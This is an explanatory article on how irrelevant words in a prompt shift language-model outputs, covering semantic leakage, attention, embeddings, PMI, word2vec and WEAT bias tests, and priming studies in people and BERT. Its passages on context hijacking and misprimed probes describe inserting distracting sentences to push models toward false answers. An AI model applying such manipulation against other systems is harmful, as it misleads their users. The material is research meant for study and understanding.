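# Semantic association and priming in large language models

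## How a word in the prompt can change an unrelated answer

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write by continuing text, and any word already in the text can affect what comes next, even if it is irrelevant. *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?* (Gonen, Blevins and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI's model GPT-4o completed "He likes yellow. He works as a" with "school bus driver".

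The model presumably links yellow with school buses because school buses in the United States and Canada are yellow. This link is an association, a learned connection that makes one concept more probable when another has come up. Models depend on associations for nearly everything they do well, but here one affected an answer it should not have. Gonen and colleagues named this effect semantic leakage, an undue influence of an irrelevant word's meaning on what a model writes. It resembles semantic priming, which psychologists have long measured in people.

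The completion is odd because the man's job depends on the colour he likes. It isn't false, since the man is invented and some bus drivers surely do like yellow. But as Beeker remarks in *Why and how AI chatbots are leaking our own information*, people know that liking yellow does not make anyone a bus driver. *Guilt by Association* (Chen, West and Gonen, 2026) sets out and then tests a kinder reading, that the model may be inferring what it can about a person from the little information it has, since somebody who likes yellow might enjoy driving a school bus. One completion is not enough to tell which reading is right.

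The May 2024 version of GPT-4o, which produced this answer, is now an old model. The basic mechanism has changed much less and can be explained using the same seven words.

### From tokens to probabilities

Before a model processes a sentence, software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Most common English words are a single token, but longer words may be split into several. For example, in *Semantic leakage*, a post on a consultancy's blog, Wood lists an older OpenAI model's most likely next tokens after a prompt about a man who likes green. One of them is "landsc", evidently the start of "landscape".

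The context is all the text a model has when it produces the next token, and the prompt is the part of the context that the user or developer supplies. The model uses the context to compute a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A logit can be any number, positive or negative. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

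P(word) = e^(logit of that word) / sum of e^(logit) over all words

Suppose the vocabulary had only three entries, "engineer", "teacher" and "bus driver", with "bus driver" treated as a single token. All the numbers here are invented. After the prompt "He works as a", the logits are 2, 1 and 0. Raising e to each logit gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the probability of "bus driver" is 1/11.11, or 9%. If adding "He likes yellow" before the prompt raises the logit of "bus driver" by 1 and leaves the other two unchanged, the total becomes 12.83 and the probability of "bus driver" rises to 2.72/12.83, or 21%.

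| Next word | Logit without "He likes yellow" | Probability | Logit with it | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| engineer | 2 | 66.5% | 2 | 57.6% |
| teacher | 1 | 24.5% | 1 | 21.2% |
| bus driver | 0 | 9.0% | 1 | 21.2% |

"Engineer" and "teacher" lost probability even though their logits didn't change, because the probabilities must add up to 100%. Researchers therefore often compare two answers directly. The odds of "bus driver" against "engineer" rose from 0.135 to 0.368, a factor of e, so the logarithm of the odds rose by exactly 1. The change in the logarithm of the odds between two answers when the concept is added to the prompt is called the log-odds shift. It measures how much one answer's logit changed relative to the other's, and other words in the vocabulary don't affect it.

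A real vocabulary has many thousands of tokens, and the first sentence would change all of their logits slightly. The model would also produce "school bus driver" one token at a time. If each word is one token, it produces "school", then "bus" with "school" in the context, then "driver". The probability of the whole phrase is the product of the probabilities of each word given the text before it. A small increase in the probability of "school" can be enough to lead to the whole phrase, since "bus" often follows "school", and "yellow" is still in the context to favour "bus" over "teacher".

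### Choosing a word

A decoding method selects each token using the model's probabilities. The simplest method, greedy decoding, always takes the most probable token. In the invented example, it gives "engineer" with or without "He likes yellow", so an observer who saw only the output would conclude that the sentence had no effect, even though it more than doubled the probability of "bus driver". But if "bus driver" had started at a logit of 1.5, the same increase of 1 would have put it above "engineer" and changed the answer every time.

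Most systems instead sample a token at random according to the probabilities. A single draw gives very little evidence of the colour's effect, but over a hundred draws the three-word model would give "bus driver" about 9 times without the colour and about 21 times with it.

Developers adjust the randomness of token selection with a setting called temperature. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) explain in *Speech and Language Processing* that each chosen token joins the context and the whole computation runs again for the next one. Temperature is applied when each token is chosen. The software divides every logit by the temperature before applying softmax. A value below 1 widens the gaps between logits and favours the leading words, and as the value approaches 0 the procedure becomes greedy decoding. A value above 1 flattens the distribution. In Jurafsky and Martin's four-word example, the top word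 has a probability of 0.44 at temperature 1 and 0.95 at temperature 0.1. At temperature 100, all four words have a probability of 0.25.

Temperature also changes how large the influence of an irrelevant word looks. With the invented logits from above:

| Temperature | "bus driver" without "He likes yellow" | "bus driver" with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6% | 10.7% |
| 1 | 9.0% | 21.2% |
| 2 | 18.6% | 27.4% |

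The colour raises the logit of "bus driver" by the same amount in every row, but it makes that answer nearly seven times as probable at a temperature of 0.5 and only about one and a half times as probable at 2. A figure for the strength of such an effect therefore means little unless the temperature is also reported.

The opening example, "school bus driver", is a single output, and Gonen and colleagues ran their prompts ten times at each temperature because outputs vary. Wood tried to reproduce the example and could not get "bus driver" from GPT-4o or GPT-3.5. His published code for GPT-4o uses a different instruction and temperature 0, so the failure does not refute the original result, but it is a reason not to assume the model always writes that completion. He also printed the five most likely next tokens for the yellow prompt from a version of GPT-3.5. "Graphic" is first with 9.67%,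 followed by "software", "freelance", "painter" and "designer". Together the five cover about 22% of the probability, and "school" may or may not have a noticeable share of the other 78%.

### How "yellow" reaches the blank

The three-word example did not explain how "yellow" adds the extra point to the logit. In a real model, attention heads carry the effect of "yellow" to the end of the prompt.

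Most current language models are transformers, networks built as a stack of similar layers. Each token has its own column running up through the stack. The column starts as a list of numbers representing the token, and every layer adds to those numbers. Much of a layer works on one column at a time. If layers did nothing else, the column above the final "a" would represent only the word "a" and its position, and the model would make the same prediction after "He works as a" as after "She was bitten by a".

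Attention heads move information between columns, always from earlier tokens to later ones. A head computes a query from the later column, and a key and a value from each column it can draw on. Each of these is a list of numbers. The head multiplies the query by each key, number by number, and adds up the products to get a score for every earlier token. After some rescaling, softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. The head then multiplies each value by its weight and adds up the results, and the network adds this sum to the later column. If a head at the final "a" puts a weight of 0.3 on "yellow", the value computed from "yellow" is multiplied by 0.3 and included in the sum. Any information in that value about colours or yellow things can now affect the logits.

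A language model could not process language without passing information between words. In their draft textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) use the example "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired". The model's representation of "it" has to draw on "chicken" and "road" before it can mean anything specific. Each layer has several attention heads working in parallel, eight in the original transformer, and each can pick up a different kind of relation between words.

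The same attention heads that let "He" in the second sentence pick up information about the man from the first can also pick up information from "yellow". Softmax gives every earlier token an attention weight above zero, although the weight can be too small to matter. How far a model ignores "yellow" when the question is about a job depends on its training. Outsiders can't check which heads were responsible in GPT-4o because OpenAI has not released the model's weights, the numbers set during training.

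### Closeness of meaning as a number

The lists of numbers in the columns are embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that stands for a text, whether a token or a whole sentence, so that texts of similar meaning lie close together. One can picture it as an arrow in a space with hundreds of dimensions. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two arrows and not on their length:

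similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (length of a × length of b)

The dot stands for the same multiply-and-add step that attention uses. The score is 1 for arrows pointing the same way, 0 for arrows at right angles, and −1 for arrows pointing in opposite directions. In an invented example with two numbers per embedding, "yellow" is (3, 1), "school bus" is (2, 2) and "accountant" is (−1, 3). The similarity of "yellow" and "school bus" is 8 divided by 8.94, or 0.89. The similarity of "yellow" and "accountant" is 0.

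Researchers need a measure of this kind because the phrase "school bus driver" does not contain the word "yellow", so a search for the word would miss the connection. An embedding model, usually separate from the model under test, can detect that the answer has become more closely related to the colour. However, the lecture notes *Vector Semantics and Embeddings* (2026) point out that "hot" and "cold" get similar embeddings despite having opposite meanings, because they appear in much the same sentences. High similarity therefore shows that two texts are about related matters, but not how they are related.

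### Base models and instruction-tuned models

The prompt "He likes yellow. He works as a" ends mid-sentence, so it suits a base model better than an instruction-tuned one. A base model has learned only to continue text, from enormous collections of writing, much of it from the web. An instruction-tuned model is a base model trained further on examples of instructions paired with good responses. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce an early failure that shows the difference. When asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, a model without instruction tuning continued with another request, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old.

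Developers usually train the model further, towards answers that people prefer and towards correct solutions to problems that software can check. The chatbots most people use have had this training. A chatbot may respond to a bare fragment with a comment or a question, so Gonen and colleagues put "Complete the sentence:" in front of the prompt for GPT-4o. That instruction is also part of the context, as is the system prompt, the hidden text a developer uses to set a chatbot's general behaviour. Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, which is added to the context too. While reasoning, a model can set the colour aside or build on it.

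### Stored and activated associations

GPT-4o learned the link between yellow and school buses during training and stores it in its weights, which stay the same from one conversation to the next. A prompt changes only the context and the activations, the temporary values that the network computes while it processes that context. Both disappear when the conversation ends.

A model can store an association without using it. Given the prompt "He works as a", the model appears from its output not to use the link it has stored between yellow and buses. Adding "He likes yellow" activates that link. The weights are identical in both cases, so comparing the two outputs measures what the context has activated, not everything the model has stored. A prompt about taxis might activate a different part of what the model has learned about the colour.

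The distinction also matters for removing the effect. Deleting "He likes yellow" removes its influence on this answer but leaves the association in place for the next prompt. Training the association out of the weights would affect every prompt, including "What colour is a school bus?", where the same link gives the right answer. Terra Blevins, one of the researchers behind the example, told Beeker that concepts "get entangled in the model space" because models learn only to predict the next word. Her explanation, which a single completion cannot confirm, raises the question of how training leads a model to connect a colour with a vehicle. Someone also has to decide which influences are undue, since a model could not write a sentence if no word affected any other. A bus driver who likes yellow harms nobody, but the example leaves open what the same mechanism causes when the prompt describes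 a patient or a job applicant.

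## How models learn that two concepts go together

Nobody gives a language model a list of concepts and the links between them. The model learns by predicting the next token of real texts, over and over. At each position, the training software computes a loss from the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

loss = −log P(actual next token)

If that token is "bus", the loss is 2.41 if the model gave it 9% and 1.56 if the model gave it 21%. The software then changes the weights slightly to reduce the loss, which raises the logit of "bus" in that context and lowers the logits of the other tokens. The update also affects the weights that carried information from "yellow" to the blank, so the link strengthens a little when "bus" comes after "yellow" in a text and weakens when something else does. After a very large number of texts, the strength of the link depends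 mostly on how much more often "bus" appears after "yellow" than in general.

### Counting co-occurrence

Two words co-occur when they appear in the same stretch of text, which may be a few words or a whole page. The raw number of co-occurrences is not very informative, because "the" co-occurs with almost everything. Pointwise mutual information, or PMI, compares that number with what chance would produce:

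PMI(x, y) = log [ P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y)) ]

P(x, y) is the share of passages that contain both words, and P(x) and P(y) are the shares that contain each one. If the words appeared independently, the ratio of P(x, y) to P(x)P(y) would be 1, and the PMI, which is the logarithm of that ratio, would be 0. Church and Hanks introduced the measure to language processing in 1990, according to Levy and Goldberg's *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* (2014).

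Suppose a collection has 1,000,000 passages and "yellow" appears in 2,000 of them. The other counts are invented too.

| Word | Passages with the word | Passages with "yellow" as well | Expected by chance | PMI with "yellow" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| school bus | 500 | 100 | 1 | 4.6 |
| accountant | 500 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| the | 900,000 | 1,800 | 1,800 | 0 |
| xanthophyll | 1 | 1 | 0.002 | 6.2 |

"School bus" appears with "yellow" a hundred times as often as chance would predict, so its score is the natural logarithm of 100, or 4.6. "The" appears with "yellow" far more often but scores 0. The last row shows a weakness of the measure. Xanthophyll, a yellow pigment in leaves, gets the highest score in the table from a single passage. Words that never appear together cause a different problem, since the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity. Researchers often replace all negative values with 0. Levy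 and Goldberg consider this somewhat reasonable, because people easily think of "snow" as going with "Canada" but rarely think of "desert" as not going with it.

PMI is closely related to the log-odds shift. "School bus" and "accountant" are equally likely in this collection overall, but "school bus" is a hundred times as likely as "accountant" in the passages that mention yellow. A program that predicted words from these counts alone would therefore raise the log-odds of "school bus" over "accountant" by 4.6 when yellow was mentioned, which equals the difference between the two words' PMI scores with yellow.

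### Word vectors as a record of association

A table of PMI scores for every pair of words would be enormous and mostly empty. Word2vec, a program released in 2013, instead gives each word an embedding, or vector, of only a few hundred numbers, and it does so without computing PMI. Its best-known version learns to tell real pairs of neighbouring words from random ones.

The program gives each word one vector for its role as a word and another for its role as a neighbour, or context. For every real pair it finds in the text, it also makes up k pairs by combining the word with randomly chosen contexts. It then adjusts the vectors so that this formula gives the probability that a pair is real:

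P(real) = 1 / (1 + e^(−w · c))

Here w · c is the dot product of the word's vector and the context's vector. Levy and Goldberg worked out what the dot product should be when training has gone as well as it can. Treat the counts in the table as counts of neighbouring pairs, and let k be 5. The program then sees "yellow" with "school bus" in 100 real pairs and in about 5 made-up ones, so the odds that such a pair is real are 20 to 1. The formula gives odds of e^(w · c), so the best dot product is the logarithm of 20, or 3.0. In general:

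w · c = PMI(w, c) − log k

In the example, this is 4.6 − 1.6, or 3.0. The program computes the old statistic, shifted by a constant, although nobody designed it to.

The result is exact only if the vectors are long enough to fit every pair independently. Levy and Goldberg trained vectors on 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia with k set to 5. With 100 numbers per word, the training objective ended 39% away from its best possible value, and with 1,000 it ended 7% away. But the lack of room also helps words with similar neighbours end up with similar vectors, so two words can be close even if they rarely appear together. Levy and Goldberg knew of no formal proof that training always does this.

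Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, used such vectors to look for associations that psychologists had found in people. Their Word Embedding Association Test, or WEAT, is modelled on the Implicit Association Test, which infers associations from how quickly people sort words into categories. WEAT uses cosine similarity in place of reaction time. It needs two sets of target words, X and Y, such as flowers and insects, and two sets of attribute words, A and B, such as pleasant and unpleasant words. Each target word w gets a score:

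s(w, A, B) = average of cos(w, a) over A − average of cos(w, b) over B

The effect size compares the two sets of targets:

d = (average s over X − average s over Y) / standard deviation of s over X and Y together

Suppose two flowers score 0.25 and 0.15 and two insects score −0.05 and −0.15. The flowers average 0.20 and the insects average −0.10. The standard deviation of all four scores is about 0.18, so the effect size is about 1.6. To check whether the difference could be due to chance, the test reshuffles the target words between X and Y in every possible way and counts how often the difference is larger than the original one.

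Caliskan and colleagues used vectors pretrained on 840 billion tokens of web text with GloVe, a program similar to word2vec. Flower names were closer to pleasant words than insect names were, with an effect size of 1.50. The vectors also predicted the actual share of women in 50 occupations, with a correlation of 0.90.

WEAT is better evidence that an association exists than of how large it is. The effect size of 1.50 would be the same if all four scores in the invented example were ten times smaller, so it does not show that the association is strong in absolute terms. It also cannot be compared with human results, because the "subjects" of the test are words, not people. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) reports that Ethayarajh and colleagues proved in 2019 that WEAT systematically overestimates bias.

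### The first links in a transformer

Recent work suggests that the co-occurrence statistics that shape word2vec's vectors also shape a transformer's weights, at least early in training. This isn't obvious, because word2vec gives "yellow" the same vector in every sentence and isn't used to write text. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) extends the account from pairs of words to pairs of a context and the word that follows it. It breaks the resulting table into separate patterns and shows that the strength of each pattern determines when the model learns it.

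Im, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, derived formulas for the weights themselves early in training. Before training, a model with weights near zero gives each of the V tokens in its vocabulary a probability of about 1/V. Each real token that follows token i then pushes its own score up and all the scores down by 1/V. After the first few updates, the weights that turn a token into predictions are therefore proportional to

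P(i) × (P(j follows i) − 1/V)

for each possible next token j. This is a table of which words directly follow which, with common words counting for more. Im and colleagues call it the bigram mapping. Two other statistics shape the remaining weights. The context mapping records which words tend to appear anywhere earlier in the text, and the interchangeability mapping records which words tend to come after the same words. The attention weights combine these, so that a head favours earlier words that have helped to predict what comes next.

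In the bigram mapping for TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, "truck" is among the words most strongly linked to "red". The context mapping links "fish" with "pond" and "flower" with "yellow". The interchangeability mapping links the opposites "happy" and "sad", the same problem that word vectors have with "hot" and "cold".

Im and colleagues compared the formulas with the weights of a three-layer model that they trained on these stories. At a low learning rate, the cosine similarity between the two stayed above 0.998 throughout 100 passes over the data. At a rate ten times higher, it was at least 0.9 after 30 passes and still above 0.7 after 100. By then the loss had fallen from 8.00 to 5.35. With a vocabulary of 3,000 words, a loss of 8.00 is equivalent to guessing at random among all of them, and 5.35 to guessing among about 210. The formulas therefore match a model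 that was still far from being able to write stories. In Pythia-1.4B, a larger open model with published copies saved during training, the match was also close early on and then weakened, starting in the lower layers.

Other studies also found that the links form early. *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (2025) reports that the vectors for individual tokens settle into their arrangement by meaning very early in training in both Pythia and OLMo, another open family. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) examined more than 1,400 saved copies of models with between 14 million and 12 billion weights. Within the first 10 to 100 training steps, the probability the models gave each word in a sentence began to correlate with how close it was in meaning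 to the words before it. The same happened in two kinds of non-transformer network.

Three simple quantities together explained up to 98% of the variation in the probabilities: the word's frequency, how often it follows the preceding few words, and its similarity in meaning to the context. This is a correlation, and the quantities overlap. With one set of word vectors, similarity to the context correlated with word frequency at almost 0.7. Michaelov and colleagues say there is no direct evidence so far that similarity plays an explicit causal role in the predictions.

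### Topic, property and fact

A high PMI shows that two words go together, but not why. "School bus" appears with "homework" because they share a topic, and with "yellow" because school buses are typically yellow. "Paris" and "France" appear together partly because many texts state that one is the capital of the other. A person would use these links for different purposes, but the counts record them all in the same way. Even the sentence "school buses are not green" adds to the count for "school bus" and "green".

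PMI also doesn't show the direction of a link, because it is the same whichever word comes first. In the invented collection, 20% of the passages that mention a school bus mention yellow, while only 5% of those that mention yellow mention a school bus. It is sensible to guess that a school bus is yellow, but usually not that something yellow is a school bus. Guessing that a man who likes yellow drives a school bus goes further still, and the counts don't support it at all.

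The TinyStories results show the mixture in a real collection. The words that Im and colleagues list for "flower" in the context mapping include a property ("yellow"), two words that belong to the setting ("garden" and "hose"), and a kind of flower ("daisy").

The difference matters when a model has to use what it has learned. Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, further trained existing models on invented facts, for example that the capital of Andoria is Copperton and that Copperton is famous for its lion. One version of the training text stated each fact directly, in ten different wordings. The other only implied the facts, for example by giving several cities a colour each and then mentioning the colour of Andoria's capital, so the model had to connect the two sentences and could not rely on which names appeared together.

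| LLaMA 3 8B, share of correct answers | Facts stated directly | Facts only implied |
|---|---|---|
| Simple question ("Which animal is Copperton famous for?") | 100% | 100% |
| The same question as multiple choice | 58.2% | 98.8% |
| Two-step question ("Which animal is the capital city of Andoria famous for?") | 38.8% | 92.5% |

After training on the direct statements, the model appeared to know the facts as long as the question resembled the training text. But it gave the city nearly the same probability after "is not" as after "is". It had learned that the names go together, but very little about how they are related. Zhang and colleagues also reset the weight changes layer by layer. The changes that let the model answer simple questions after training on the direct statements were mostly in the middle layers, while those needed for reasoning were in the lowest third.

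The experiment used models from 2024 and only 20 pairs of facts, and a model's original training presents a well-known fact in far more varied ways. Still, earlier work that Zhang and colleagues cite found that models made a similar error with facts from their original training. When asked for the capital of Canada, models sometimes answered "Toronto", which appears with "Canada" more often than "Ottawa" does.

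### How context retrieves an association

Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues produced a more striking version of this error in *Do LLMs dream of elephants (when told not to)?* (2024). OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) correctly completed "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris". When they put "The Eiffel Tower is not in Chicago" in front, the completion changed to "Chicago", even though the added sentence is true and gives no reason to change the answer. They called this effect context hijacking.

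They then tested it on a set of 21,919 prompts, each with a true and a false answer. For instance, they put "Do not think of Guam" up to five times before a prompt about the Eiffel Tower. With such additions, the false answer was more probable than the true one for a significantly larger share of prompts, and the share grew with more repetitions. This happened in GPT-2, LLaMA-2-7B and two versions of Google's Gemma. However, the word "not" had some effect on the instruction-tuned Gemma, and the Eiffel Tower example required a more elaborate prompt in LLaMA-2.

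Some of this could be copying, since a word becomes more probable simply by appearing in the context, an effect called contextual entrainment. Jiang and colleagues argue that copying does not explain all of it, because words close in meaning to the false answer also worked. However, their example is "France" for the false answer "French", and these words are too similar to separate copying from association by meaning very well.

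"Do LLMs Dream of Elephants (When Told Not To)?" proposes that a model works like an associative memory, in which parts of a pattern call up the rest. "France" and "capital" each point towards "Paris", and together they are enough to retrieve it. The paper studies this with an artificial task in which every word is a string of hidden yes-or-no traits. A one-layer transformer sees words that share most of their traits with the answer, but never the answer itself, and has to name the missing word.

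With three traits, the words run from 000 to 111. Suppose the answer is 111 and the context contains its neighbours 011, 101 and 110, which each differ from it in one trait. In the solution that Jiang and colleagues constructed, attention gives every context word equal weight and adds them up. The value matrix, the set of weights that determines what a head passes on, stores which words are neighbours. Each context word adds a point to each of its neighbours. The word 111 gets three points, 001, 010 and 100 get two each, and the rest get none, so the model answers 111.

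Adding 001, 010 and 100 to the context, twice each, gives 000 six points and leaves 111 with three. The answer changes even though all the original clues are still there. The model doesn't use word order, so it can't represent "not", and a sentence that denies a link supplies the same clues as one that asserts it.

Jiang and colleagues proved that their solution can reach any desired accuracy if the context is long enough. They also trained transformers on the task and found that replacing the learned value matrices with the constructed one did not reduce accuracy much. But the models had only one layer and the task used invented words, and Jiang and colleagues claim only that the mechanism partially explains hijacking in real models. Unlike copying, the mechanism explains how "yellow" could raise the probability of "school bus" when neither "school" nor "bus" is in the prompt.

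### What further training changes

GPT-2 is very small by current standards, so its answer about Chicago is no guide to how a 2026 model would respond. There is also evidence that models rely less on co-occurrence as training continues. *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (2025) examined how models learn to connect a token that stands for something in the surroundings with a separate token for the corresponding word in speech. Early in training, how often the two tokens had appeared together explained much of how well a model used one to predict the other. Transformers later kept improving in ways these counts did not explain. The performance of the LSTM, an older kind of network, continued to track the counts and hardly improved.

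The amount of training text also matters. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) followed Pythia and OLMo3 through training with two tests of creative word use, which require less obvious links than those between words that often appear together. Without enough training text, the models barely acquired this ability, and repetition and co-occurrence dominated their output. In a related finding, Michaelov and colleagues showed that larger models move further away from predictions based on single words and short sequences.

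None of these studies shows that the early links disappear. Im and colleagues found that Pythia kept much of the original structure for a long time while its weights gradually changed to encode richer knowledge, and they expect the early associations to anchor later learning.

### Why a model needs associations

A model without such links could only repeat sequences it had already seen. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 3 × 10^23 possible five-word sequences, far more than any collection of text could contain. Almost every paragraph a user writes is new, and the model has to continue it anyway. If the paragraph is about a pond, a link between "pond" and "fish" helps the model continue it even if those exact sentences never appeared in its training text.

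Michaelov and colleagues point out that a word in a coherent text should usually be close in meaning to the words before it. Because people write coherently, favouring such words can help a model predict text. They suggest that this may also partly explain why models' predictions agree with facts about the world.

The same habit could lead a model to predict that a man who likes yellow drives a school bus. Writers usually have a reason for mentioning that a character likes yellow, so something yellow is probably more likely to follow. A model that uses the colour to predict the next word will have a lower loss on such texts, and training will reinforce that use. The loss doesn't identify the cases where the colour has no bearing on the man's job. The model can learn to ignore the colour in those cases only from texts where a similar detail turns out not to matter.

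## Priming and anchoring tests borrowed from psychology

Psychologists were measuring how one word affects the response to another decades before large language models existed. They call the earlier word or sentence the prime and the later item, which people respond to, the target. Semantic priming is a change in the response to a target caused by a prime related to it in meaning. Researchers have since tried the same word pairs on language models, but what they measure in a model is quite different from what they measure in a person.

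### Bread, butter and reaction times

In *Facilitation in Recognizing Pairs of Words*, Meyer and Schvaneveldt (1971) showed 12 high-school students two strings of letters at a time, one above the other. The students pressed "yes" if both strings were words and "no" otherwise. Some pairs were commonly associated words, such as BREAD and BUTTER or NURSE and DOCTOR. Others recombined the same words, such as BREAD and DOCTOR, so the words themselves could not explain a difference between the two kinds of pair. Non-words such as MARB resembled real words. Each student started with $3 and lost some of it for slow answers and mistakes.

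The students took 855 milliseconds on average to say "yes" to an associated pair and 940 to an unassociated one. Eleven of the 12 were more than 30 milliseconds faster on associated pairs. They also made slightly fewer mistakes on those pairs, so carelessness doesn't explain their speed. A second group of 12 decided whether the two strings were the same kind, both words or both non-words. They took 1,055 milliseconds for associated pairs and 1,172 for unassociated ones.

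Neither task requires thinking about meaning. A student can confirm that BUTTER is a word without considering its connection to bread. The correct response was the same for both kinds of word pair, and the association mostly changed how quickly the students gave it.

Both strings appeared at once in this experiment, so calling one "earlier" needs some justification. The students seem to have read the top string first, since they rejected a pair with one non-word 183 milliseconds sooner when the non-word was on top. Later experiments usually show the prime before the target, which lets researchers vary the time between them. Some also include a neutral prime. Compared with that, a related prime speeds up the response and an unrelated one can slow it down. The 85-millisecond difference may therefore combine a speedup from related words with a slowdown from unrelated ones, and the same uncertainty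 applies to the tests on models.

### Spreading activation

Meyer and Schvaneveldt considered two main explanations. Retrieving a word from memory might send some excitation to nearby words and make them easier to retrieve. Or memory might work like a magnetic tape, where moving between two locations takes longer the further apart they are. Their data could not distinguish between these explanations.

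The first idea became spreading activation, the standard account, and Collins and Loftus published its best-known version in 1975. In this account, concepts are nodes in a network, and more closely related concepts have stronger links. Reading a word activates its node, and some of the activation spreads along the links. The reader recognises a word faster if its node is already partly active. Koriat (1981) describes the usual assumption that activation weakens gradually as it spreads from the original concept.

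In a simple computer version, each node passes on its activation multiplied by the strength of the link and by a decay factor below 1. As an invented example, suppose "yellow" has an activation of 1, the link from "yellow" to "school bus" has a strength of 0.6, the link from "school bus" to "driver" has a strength of 0.5, and the decay factor is 0.8.

school bus: 1 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48

driver: 0.48 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.19

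A person who has just read "yellow" should recognise "school bus" a little faster and "driver" very slightly faster. The theory doesn't imply that the person will think a man who likes yellow drives a bus.

### The priming studies that failed to replicate

Psychologists have also used the word "priming" for bolder claims about behaviour. In a 1996 experiment, students who had worked with words about old age then walked more slowly down a corridor. Doyen and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2012 with automatic timing and found no effect. In a second experiment, they found slower walking only when the people running the sessions expected it. Other teams failed to reproduce similar results, and in 2022 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called behavioural priming research "effectively dead".

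Semantic priming has held up much better than behavioural priming. People reliably recognise a word faster after seeing a related one, and recent work has found this effect across many languages. Recognising "butter" 85 milliseconds sooner is also a far smaller claim than a change in how people walk.

The school bus driver example resembles the discredited behavioural priming experiments in one respect, because an irrelevant word changes what the model does and not just how quickly it responds. Whether such words will shift a model's answers can only be learned by testing models, not from the good record of semantic priming in people or the failure of behavioural priming. Researchers can still repeat the psychologists' mistakes in these tests, for instance by writing a few prompts by hand and publishing only the ones that work.

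### Surprisal instead of reaction time

A standard transformer does about the same amount of computation for an expected word as for an unexpected one, so its speed says nothing about priming. Researchers look at the probability of the target word instead, often in the form of surprisal, which is the training loss for that word with the logarithm taken to base 2:

surprisal(word) = −log₂ P(word given the context)

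A word with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and each further halving adds another bit. Misra, Ettinger and Rayz (2020), in *Exploring BERT's Sensitivity to Lexical Cues using Tests from Semantic Priming*, define a model's counterpart to the 85 milliseconds, which they call facilitation:

facilitation = surprisal after an unrelated prime − surprisal after a related prime

A positive value means that the related prime made the target more probable than the unrelated one did. In the earlier three-word example, "bus driver" had a probability of 9.0% without the colour and 21.2% with it. If an unrelated sentence left that probability at 9.0%, the surprisal of "bus driver" would be 3.47 bits after the unrelated sentence and 2.24 bits after "He likes yellow", so the facilitation would be about 1.2 bits.

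The log-odds shift in that example was 1 in natural logarithms, or 1.44 bits. Facilitation was about 0.2 bits smaller because, unlike the log-odds shift, it depends on the whole vocabulary. If the colour had also raised the logits of many other jobs, facilitation could have been zero or negative despite a clear association.

Surprisal has some support as a stand-in for human responses. Misra and colleagues cite earlier work in which it predicted how long people spend reading a word. *Strong Prediction*, a 2024 study, used surprisal from OpenAI's GPT-3 to predict the N400, an electrical brain response that reflects the processing of a word's meaning. Surprisal explained more of the variation in the N400 than the cosine similarity between the word and its context did. These results make surprisal a sensible choice, but they do not establish a fixed conversion from bits of surprisal to milliseconds.

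### Priming word pairs in BERT

BERT, which Google released in 2018, fills in a missing word using the text on both sides of the gap. Misra and colleagues tested two versions, with 110 million and 340 million weights, both small by current standards. They took their words from the Semantic Priming Project, a public collection of reaction times from 768 people. Each item has a target word (such as "pilot"), a related prime ("airplane") and an unrelated prime ("table"). The model then filled the gap in "airplane. I wanted to become a ___" and in "table. I wanted to become a ___".

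The researchers expected a prime's effect to depend on how much the rest of the sentence constrained the missing word. Almost any object could complete "He lost the ___ yesterday", but very few could complete "She opened the door using a ___". They measured this constraint as the probability of the most likely word before adding any prime, averaged over the two versions of BERT. Each of the 2,112 items appeared in ten sentences, ranging from least to most constraining, and in a neutral sentence that gave no clue to the word.

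Related primes made the target more probable in weakly constraining sentences, most of all in the neutral one, and the effect shrank steadily as the constraint increased. People show a similar pattern, in that priming affects a wider range of words when the sentence constrains the next word less. This pattern also helps explain why the effect of a colour is so easy to see in "He works as a". The sentence gives a model few other cues, so even a weak association can affect its prediction.

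In sentences that strongly constrained the missing word, a related prime often made the target word less likely. BERT-large gave "bacon" a probability of 0.78 in "she cooked up some eggs, ___, and toast" when the prime was "meteorite". When the prime was "pork", "bacon" dropped out of the top five, and "eggs" was the most likely word at 0.20. In a sentence about a young artist who spent many hours a day on something, "painting" had a probability of 0.79 after "champagne" and 0.10 after "drawing", a facilitation of about −3 bits. After "drawing", the model gave "drawing" itself a probability of 0.88.

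Because of these reversals, Misra and colleagues added a stricter test. They counted an item as primed only if the related word also made the target more probable than it was with no prime. By this test, fewer than half of the items showed priming in the most constraining sentences. The comparison with no prime is useful because a related prime can appear to help merely because the unrelated prime lowered the target's probability more.

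### Misprimed questions

The "drawing" example is hard to interpret because the prime was itself a good answer. Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, instead put a wrong answer and a question mark before a factual sentence, as in "Talk? Birds can ___", and called the added word a misprime. BERT-large completed "Birds can ___" with "fly" when nothing came before it, but with "talk" after the misprime. It completed "Cicero? Platonism is named after ___" with "Cicero".

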